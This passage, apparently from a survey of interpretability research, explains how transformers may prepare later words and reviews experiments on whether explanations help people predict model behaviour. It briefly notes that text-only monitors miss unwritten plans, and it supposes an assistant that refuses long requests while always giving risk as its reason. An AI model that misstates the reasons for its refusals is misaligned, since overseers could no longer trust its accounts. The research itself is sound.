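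Attribution also reveals little about when the model arrived at a word. Suppose "dog" receives a high score for "barking". The model may have first identified "barking" as a likely answer when it processed "from", or it may have done so as early as "dog". The score could be the same in both cases because it compares only the input text with the output logit. To tell them apart, a researcher has to examine and change the model's internal activity at "dog".

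## Looking inside: whether models prepare words before they write them

To find out whether a transformer has a later word ready before it writes the words that lead up to it, researchers need to record its vectors while it runs, and also overwrite them and let it continue. The chain rule doesn't settle this question, and the answer matters in practice because anyone who monitors only a model's text can't see a plan it never writes down.

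### A circuit that copies

The standard example of a circuit is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely as the next token. Two attention heads in different layers do this together:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the token just before. The vector at "sat" therefore records that "cat" came before it.
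2. At the last position, where the token is "cat", a head in a later layer attends to positions that have "cat" on record as the token before. It finds "sat" and raises the logit of "sat".

A one-layer model can't do this, because the later head relies on the earlier head's output. Unlike the pair table, an induction head stores no pairs, so it works even on two tokens that never appeared together in training.

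Olsson and colleagues used this property to find induction heads. They gave models a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it, so knowledge of English couldn't help. They classified a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and if its output raised that token's logit.

This test shows what a head does but not how much the model depends on it. To measure that, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models and checked how much the models still benefited from earlier text. Models normally predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th because they have more text to draw on, and this advantage shrank greatly without the induction heads. The heads also formed early in training, just as the advantage rose sharply. When the researchers changed the model's design so that the heads formed at a different time,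 the timing of the rise changed too. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. The researchers describe their case as "circumstantial" evidence that induction heads explain most of this ability.

The description "find an earlier occurrence and copy what followed" is also only approximate. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues studied transformers trained on artificial sequences in which each token depends on the few before it. They showed that the circuit can also use partial matches, and that trained models do so. In a simple version, an earlier position where $m$ of the preceding tokens match gets a weight of $e^{\beta m}$, where $\beta$ depends on the size of the attention weights.

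Suppose a text ends with "the old". Earlier it contained "the old dog" once, "an old cat" three times, and ten other places where neither word matched. Strict copying would give "dog" a probability of 1. If $\beta$ is 2, the full match has a weight of 54.6, each match on "old" alone has a weight of 7.4, and each of the other places has a weight of 1. "Dog" then gets a probability of 0.63 and "cat" gets 0.26. Attention to a marker with no content at the start of the text can add the same small amount to every candidate, so that tokens that haven't appeared yet don't get a probability of zero. This may be one use for such a marker.

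### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe tests whether a vector contains a particular piece of information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes on rhyming couplets. They gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and saved the vectors at the line break, before the model had written anything. They then trained a probe to predict the last word of the model's second line from the vector $h$:

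$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training sets $W$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe does well on new couplets, the vector must contain something that correlates with the rhyme.

But the model may never use that information. An attention head at the line break might attend to "fright" and copy information about its sound without any later part of the model using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far in advance, even though the model doesn't need to plan them.

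Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in one of its internal vectors. Ma and Rui ran a model on the line ending in "fright" and again on the same line ending in "fear". They saved a vector from the "fear" run, put it in the same place in the "fright" run, and let the model write. In one case the second line ended with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". To check whether any disturbance would have the same effect, they also tried a vector of zeros and a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Each produced the new rhyme rarely or never.

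Patching a whole vector changes everything the model has stored at that position. To change only one thing, researchers need to separate the vector into features. Individual neurons don't work well as features because many respond to several unrelated things. Instead, researchers train an auxiliary network that represents the same activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given text. Each number measures one feature, and a person (or another language model) names the feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A researcher can then set the "rabbit" feature to zero, or add it where it was absent, without changing the other features.

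### A rabbit at the end of the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, writes verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

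Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The sound of "grab it" had activated rhyme features, which in turn activated the features for both words. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

The researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" at one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and 70% of the resulting lines ended with that word. One poem began "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", and with "rabbit" added, its second line became "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit."

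That line no longer rhymes, but its earlier words still lead up to the rabbit. Adding a word shows that the model can write towards a word someone else chose. The suppression experiment is better evidence of what the model normally does, because the model had come up with the suppressed word itself.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or their tools may have missed the features. They traced connections in a substitute model with 30 million features, which only approximates Claude, and then tested the results on Claude itself. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The study therefore shows that this kind of planning can happen, but not how often.

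### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning.

For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is forward planning, but it would be backward planning only if representing "Austin" also caused the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

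In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article, "an", depends on a word the model hasn't written yet, "accountant". They tested 458 such descriptions of jobs and objects on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, which anyone can download.

All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". The models in between did better with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. In a similar task about animals, the small models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the correct number after the wrong verb, so their mistakes didn't always come from failing to work out the answer.

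In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. They activated features for saying "an", which raised its logit. Hanna and Ameisen tested this explanation in several ways:

- Where a model had succeeded, they set the planning features to zero. The probability of "an" fell, but the probability of "a" hardly changed in cases where "a" was right.
- Where a model had failed, they multiplied the planning features by five. This greatly raised the probability of "an", even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.
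- They repeated the changes while holding all the other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so "accountant" must work largely through the features for saying "an" and not by raising the logit directly.

The difference between "a" and "an" makes sense because "a" is more common. A model that always chooses "a" over "an", whatever word comes next, will usually be right, so it needs the planned word only when the correct article is "an".

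The model might treat "an accountant" as one chunk, with no planning involved. Hanna and Ameisen respond that the animal task gave similar results, and "is 1 dog" is a much less plausible chunk. But when they used the same approach in Spanish, where the model had to choose between *el* and *la*, they found few planning features, and changing those features had little effect.

### Couplets in Qwen3

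All of this planning reaches only one or two tokens ahead. To look for longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a full rhyme. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added the features for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

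Hanna and Ameisen also tested for backward planning, in which the model shapes a line to suit its planned rhyme. If the model had done this, the new line should make the new rhyme easier to reach than the old line did. They removed the last word from both lines and had the model complete each one while they kept adding the features for the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either line. The added features had changed the words in the middle, but those changes didn't make the rhyme easier to reach.

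The larger models mostly wrote the second line with little planning until they neared its end. Features for "near the end of a line" then became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which carried the rhyme sound forward. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model prepared a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before it wrote "in the night".

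### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, including some much larger than Hanna and Ameisen's. Their probes could identify the rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. But in general text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

The patching results were very different. The table shows how often the model's second line took on the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the vectors in every layer at one position. They used five pairs of prompts and 20 samples for each.

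| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information it had stored at the line break. The other models kept using the rhyme word itself, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Researchers using only probes would have concluded that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B prepared their rhymes there, though that preparation had almost no effect on what the models wrote.

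In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Replacing a single layer's vector at the rhyme word worked well in early layers and then lost its effect, while replacing one at the line break began to work and succeeded 63% of the time at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. When they changed only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, 57% of the lines took on the other rhyme.

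The 63% is imprecise because the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. A separate experiment with far more prompts also found the effect in Gemma-3-27B but not in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, so the difference between the models seems reliable. But Ma and Rui checked only whether the last word had the new rhyme, not whether the words before it led up to that rhyme, so their result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't establish backward planning.

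### Planning in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that pointed to a later word. Suppressing the feature also had to change the next token, change at least one token before the later word, and remove that word. They found no such feature for "habit". Features for that word affected the output only at the very end, where cues from the sound of the first line and from "had to" combined to select it.

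The same model sometimes planned when it wrote computer programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which is item 1 in Python because the language counts from 0. A feature for "1" was active when the model was about to write a comma, several tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never referred to item 1, and failed the task.

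Nainani and colleagues examined 60 tasks that the model could solve and classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Some cases were unclear because the later word was already in the prompt, or because suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense.

They also tested the base version of the model, which hadn't been trained on instructions. It solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one planned task, it prepared for both the right token and a wrong one, and it reached the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the wrong one. They conclude that training on instructions improves an ability to plan that the base model already has. The comparison favours the instruction-trained model, though, because they chose only tasks that this model could solve.

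### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. A model may represent "rabbit" after reading "carrot" because rabbits could well come up in the next few words. If the same activity also helps it eight words later, the model has benefited without preparing anything especially for later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) concerns activity that helps with later tokens but not with the next one. Nainani and colleagues report that the paper found little sign of looking ahead in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen instead test whether the later word shapes the words before it.

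The models themselves also differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both answered the same carrot prompt with a rhyme, but by different methods. Size is part of the reason, since larger Qwen3 models plan more. Size can't be the only reason, because Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break and Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters, doesn't. Ma and Rui don't know whether Gemma's design or its training causes this difference.

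Rhyming doesn't require preparation, because a transformer can attend to the first line at any time and find a rhyme when it needs one. To choose "an", it has to anticipate the next word, which isn't in the text yet. Articles are also far more common than couplets in training text, so a model gains more by learning to plan for articles. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning only after they have used up simpler ways to lower their loss.

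They also suggest that ordinary training weakens the incentive to plan. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", much as the models in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle were given the correct earlier steps. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it might encourage more planning. None of these studies tested that directly.

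There is good evidence that some models prepare a word a token or two ahead and choose the words before it to fit. The evidence that a model shapes a whole line around its ending comes from one model, whose parameters Anthropic hasn't released, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. The open models in these studies failed to plan a couplet, but they are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may behave differently.

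### Counting towards a line break

Preparing a word also matters in less literary tasks. Many documents have a fixed line width, and a model that continues one has to predict where each line ends. It has to do this from a list of token numbers, without seeing how much room is left as a person would. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

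In their main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. It does this in four steps:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line contains so far. Each makes a rough estimate by multiplying a number of tokens by about four, the average length of a token, and correcting for unusually long or short ones. Together they are fairly accurate.
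2. Other heads estimate the line width from the distance between earlier line breaks.
3. Further heads compare the two. They attend strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width, and each responds most at a different distance from the edge. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several together can tell them apart.
4. Near the end of the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, features for a line break raise that token's logit and lower the logit of "aluminum".

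The model stores the count as a position on a twisting curve, not as one number that grows along the line. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along this curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. On a straight scale, keeping 150 values distinguishable would require some very large numbers. A curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without such large numbers. It also makes the comparison in the third step possible, because an attention head can rotate the curve for the count until a count of, say, 46 lines up with a width of 50.

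To check that the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from an early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. They then replaced the vector for 42 characters with the average vector for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

A simple probe could have misled the researchers. A probe that assumed the model represents the count along a straight line predicted it almost perfectly, although the model doesn't represent it that way. At first the researchers used only probes and patching and made little progress, because they were looking for different quantities from the ones the model represents separately. They then used the features to work out which quantities to look for.

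Claude decides whether to break a line based on the word it is most likely to write, so "aluminum" helps to cause the line break that comes before it, much as "accountant" helps to cause "an". The task description "predict the next token" would not have led anyone to this mechanism. A more detailed description wouldn't have settled it either, because a sensible designer might have had the model add up the probabilities of all the words that are too long and assign the total to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this, and Claude doesn't appear to do it.

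### When the circuit is the whole model

These explanations cover narrow tasks, but they can still involve many parts. Nainani and colleagues' circuit for the single word "habit" had about 26,000 elements, each a feature at a particular layer and position, and it only had to recover 60% of the model's original prediction. The method behind the rabbit and accountant studies also takes the attention patterns as given. It can show what an attention head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended where it did.

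Predicting the next token in general includes rhyming, counting, grammar, arithmetic and everything else that text involves. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a search for the circuit behind this general task may return the entire model. That answer would be correct, but a person would still have as much to understand as before.

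Sun and Toneva propose comparing models instead of explaining each one from scratch. They make altered copies of a model by changing parts that don't affect the task, so the same explanation should apply to all the copies. If a second model's internal vectors are about as similar to the copies' vectors as the original's are, the two models probably work in the same way. They score this from 0 to 1.

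They tested it on models they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some models sorted the list, while others detected duplicates by counting. All were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. The different sorting methods scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting methods.

The score also separated two families of language models on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of the models' circuits. If a small model and a large one match, researchers could study the small one instead.

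Sun and Toneva also used the score to compare how GPT-2 predicts different kinds of tokens with how it labels parts of speech. The match was closer for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation than for tokens in general. This suggests that GPT-2 relies more on grammar for those tokens, but the score doesn't show what method the two tasks share.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a complete circuit may not have a single correct explanation. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and others that one network can contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour, and that one circuit can fit several algorithms.

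An imaginary network shows how this can happen. It must answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. One internal unit outputs 1 when at least one switch is on, and another outputs 1 when both are. The network subtracts the second output from the first and answers "yes" if the result is 1.

| Switches on | First unit | Second unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 0 | Yes |
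| Both | 1 | 1 | No |

One researcher might say that the network works out "either" and "both" and rules out the cases where both are on. Another might say that it counts the switches that are on, with one unit detecting a count of at least 1 and the other a count of 2. Both descriptions match every number in the table and imply the same result if someone switched a unit off, so researchers couldn't use probes or patching to choose between them.

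The rabbit may be a case of this. The features Lindsey and colleagues found respond to rabbits in general, not specifically to plans about rabbits. One could say that Claude chose a goal and worked backwards from it, or that "carrot" and the rhyme activated "rabbit", which made "like a starving" more probable. The experiments show that the "rabbit" features affected both the ending and the words before it, which is what Hanna and Ameisen mean by planning. They don't show whether anything in the model corresponds to having a goal.

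## Experiments that test whether explanations help people

An explanation can be accurate and still not help the person who reads it. To test whether it helps, researchers ask people to predict what a model will do, with and without the explanation. If the explanation taught them something about the model, their predictions should be better with it.

### Measuring the gain

The usual measure is the difference between two accuracies:

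$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of people's predictions that match what the model did. Suppose 20 people each predict whether a chat assistant will answer or refuse 50 requests, and they get 620 of the 1,000 predictions right. Another 20 people, who also read explanations of the assistant's behaviour, get 670 right. The gain is 0.67 − 0.62, or five percentage points. Reporting only the 67% would credit the explanations with many correct predictions that people could make without them. Even the five-point gain is hard to distinguish from luck. The margin of error would be about four points if every prediction were independent, and it is probably larger because predictions by the same person are related.

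In the simplest version of the test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, people see an input with its explanation and predict the output. Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that this is often trivial, because many explanations give away the answer. For example, someone who reads "It refused because the request mentions a weapon" can predict the assistant's reply without understanding the assistant.

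Hase and Bansal avoided this leak with two tests. In the forward test, people studied some explained examples and then predicted the model's output on new inputs. Doing this well depends on carrying a general pattern over to new cases. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input, so they needed to know which parts of the original input mattered.

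People can also score well by ignoring the model and always giving the true answer, which earns 90% if the model is right 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which lowers that score to 50%. They also made people predict the model's answer in every case, since a method that explains only a few easy cases would otherwise look better than it is.

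### Five kinds of explanation, 32 students

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two small classifiers. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME shows how much each of a few words or facts pushed the prediction up or down, according to a simple formula fitted to the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Anchor gives a rule, such as "if the review contains this word, the prediction will almost certainly stay the same". The prototype method shows the most similar example the model has learned from. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite explanation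 combines all four.

The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the explanations. Two columns split the answers by subject (reviews and incomes), and the other two split the same answers by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
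| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes, LIME on incomes and prototypes in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the usual threshold, about one would look significant by chance. The margins of error ran from 8 to 13 points, so the other methods may have helped too little for the experiment to detect. Every student also did the round without explanations first, so seeing the same cases again could have raised some scores by itself.

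In one of the failures, the classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the prediction flipped to negative. Only 7 of 13 students predicted the flip. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't cover the edited sentence.

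The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the highest rated, although they produced no clear gain. On film reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range includes zero, so Hase and Bansal's results don't show whether people can tell which explanations help them.

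### When people can see the whole model

Explanations such as LIME's only approximate a model, which might be why they help so little. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues removed that possibility in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) by showing people the model itself. The model estimated the price of a New York apartment by adding up a few terms, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

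Some people saw a version of the model that used two facts about the apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for the ordinary test apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. For each apartment in the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

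People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, people who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula. No explanation could be more faithful than the model's own formula, but eight terms seem to have been too many for people to use.

Understanding the model also did not lead people to use it better. Their own price estimates were no closer to the predictions of the clear two-fact model than to those of the hidden eight-fact model. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

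The researchers tested whether people would notice a serious mistake by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, more than any sensible buyer would pay for them. The researchers expected the model's price to be far too high, and they measured how far people's own estimates were from it.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Result for the odd apartment |
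|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People who saw the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | The same |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people read a warning that the layout was unusual | The same as in 1 and 2 without the warning, no significant difference with it |

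The third experiment also measured how far the model changed people's minds. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the clear two-fact model and the hidden eight-fact model. Whether the hidden model's predictions were labeled "Model" or "Human Expert" also made no significant difference.

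Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, a short warning about the unusual layout removed the disadvantage, which fits this account. Estimating the price before seeing the model may have worked the same way, by making people look at the apartment first.

The researchers found the weak spot in their model by reading its formula, where the large bathroom coefficient stood out. The formula helped these experts debug the model because they had time and were looking for a fault, but it didn't help members of the public who were estimating one price after another and had no reason to suspect one. The evidence about experts is only an anecdote, while the evidence about the public comes from controlled experiments. Together they suggest that people need a reason to look for a mistake as well as the means to find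 it.

### Predicting GPT-4's next answer

A chat assistant usually explains itself in words because it has no short formula to show. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested such explanations on 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question that needed some background knowledge, in the style of "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", along with GPT-4's answer. Hong and Roth told them to predict GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question, rather than give their own. The volunteers then read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again.

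Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The gain depended on how the researchers had altered the question:

| How the follow-up differed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed ("If there were a president instead…") | 36% | 40% |
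| Relevant facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| "All" changed to "some", and similar | 82% | 84% |

Each row is based on 100 predictions, so even the largest gain is only six answers. Hong and Roth write that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy, but accuracy didn't change in one of these rows and fell in another. The type of follow-up mattered far more than the explanation did. A researcher who tested only questions with added facts would report a benefit three times the average.

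The volunteers' notes suggest when explanations help people predict a model's answers. One explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer used this to work out what GPT-4 would say about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the second example to illustrate details that sound relevant but don't determine the model's next answer. Such details sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

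Confidence changed much more than accuracy, rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that explanations, used appropriately, might foster trust in AI systems. But the volunteers in this experiment were still wrong more than a third of the time. If they had been deciding when to rely on GPT-4, the explanations would have made them more confident in their decisions without making those decisions much better.

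Hong and Roth acknowledge that even a larger gain wouldn't have shown that the explanations were faithful. Suppose an assistant refuses every request longer than 200 words but always gives risk as the reason. If risky requests tend to be long, people who read these explanations will get better at predicting refusals, even though the refusals depend only on length. The gain would disappear in a test on short risky requests and long harmless ones.

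### Which sentence mattered?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and many people read this text as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on.

The researchers used reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for school-level maths problems. They deleted one sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. They set the temperature to 0 so that random sampling couldn't explain the change. Then 80 native English speakers with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions, with bonuses for high scores. Each question asked which of four sentences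 was a cause and showed what the model wrote when the cause was deleted.

Readers chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was right about 40% of the time, so agreement was some evidence that an answer was correct, although most such answers were wrong.

In one question, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the model eventually writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started planning what to work out instead of listing the facts. A more obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the number in the problem.

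This example also shows a limit of the test. A reader who picks the restated fact has still identified where the information appears. Deleting one sentence at a time can't show that a sentence mattered if the model can get the same information from elsewhere in the text. The result is therefore strong evidence that people can't predict the effect of a deletion, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the written argument. The effect of a deletion still matters to someone monitoring a model, because a sentence that looks like the decisive step may have had no effect.

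### How often researchers test explanations on people

Experiments like these seem to be rare. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", and read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 included a human test, 109 did not and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers with a human test make up 0.7% of the 18,254.

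The arithmetic is right, but 0.7% is a minimum. Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as having no test on people without reading them. Their list of search phrases doesn't include "user study", a common name for such a test. The abstract of the apartment study reports 3,800 participants but uses none of these phrases, so the search would have missed it.

Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at only 7%, though the true figure could be higher. They cite a review by Nauta and others, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences tested explanations on users. That sample is much smaller and comes only from prominent conferences, but reading papers finds experiments more reliably than searching abstracts. By either estimate, most papers that propose an explanation method offer no evidence that it helps people.

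Some of the existing tests are poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used questions like "Do you think this is explainable?", which measure the kind of impression that Hase and Bansal couldn't connect with accuracy.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers give the explanations to a language model instead and have it predict what another model will do. They then calculate the gain as before.

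*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how tests that use models as stand-ins for people can go wrong. The stand-ins predicted the outputs of text classifiers, one of which sorted short biographies by occupation. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, the main stand-in scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, without examples or explanations. A score of 0.7 requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The stand-in may have done this because the same misleading texts lead both models to the same wrong answers.

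Explanations then added little. For the category "dentist", one method produced the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", and another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty". On the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the stand-in averaged 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped most clearly when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, because the stand-in was less able to do well by solving the task itself.

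Hiding the category names behind labels such as Class 0 and Class 1 does not fully solve this problem. The stand-in then has to learn what each class means from the examples and explanations, and an explanation can score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately useless explanation that gave only the name of the predicted category. It revealed that Class 0 was "surgeon", but not how the classifier recognises surgeons. It still outscored every real method of the same kind, because the stand-in could use what it already knew about surgeons.

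Language models that stand in for people also differ from the people they replace. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points on average for a strong language-model judge and about 31 for a weak one, compared with 2 for the volunteers. On the questions that the volunteers answered, the judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A method that helps a language model predict another model may therefore help a person very little.

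### People playing the next-token game

All these tests had few possible answers, whereas next-token prediction has tens of thousands. People are also surprisingly bad at predicting the next token.

For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built a website where players guessed the most likely next token in ordinary web text and saw the correct token after each guess. The 60 players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

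Part of the gap between players and models arises because players had to guess fragments of words, divided as they are in the model's vocabulary. The researchers left out tokens that players couldn't enter. When they counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. That filter may also favour people, because it removes many rare names that were in a model's training data but that a person hasn't seen.

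Guessing one token ignores the rest of the distribution, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed a second game to estimate players' probabilities. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, but people can compare two tokens. If $h(y)$ is a person's probability for the correct token $y$, then

$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

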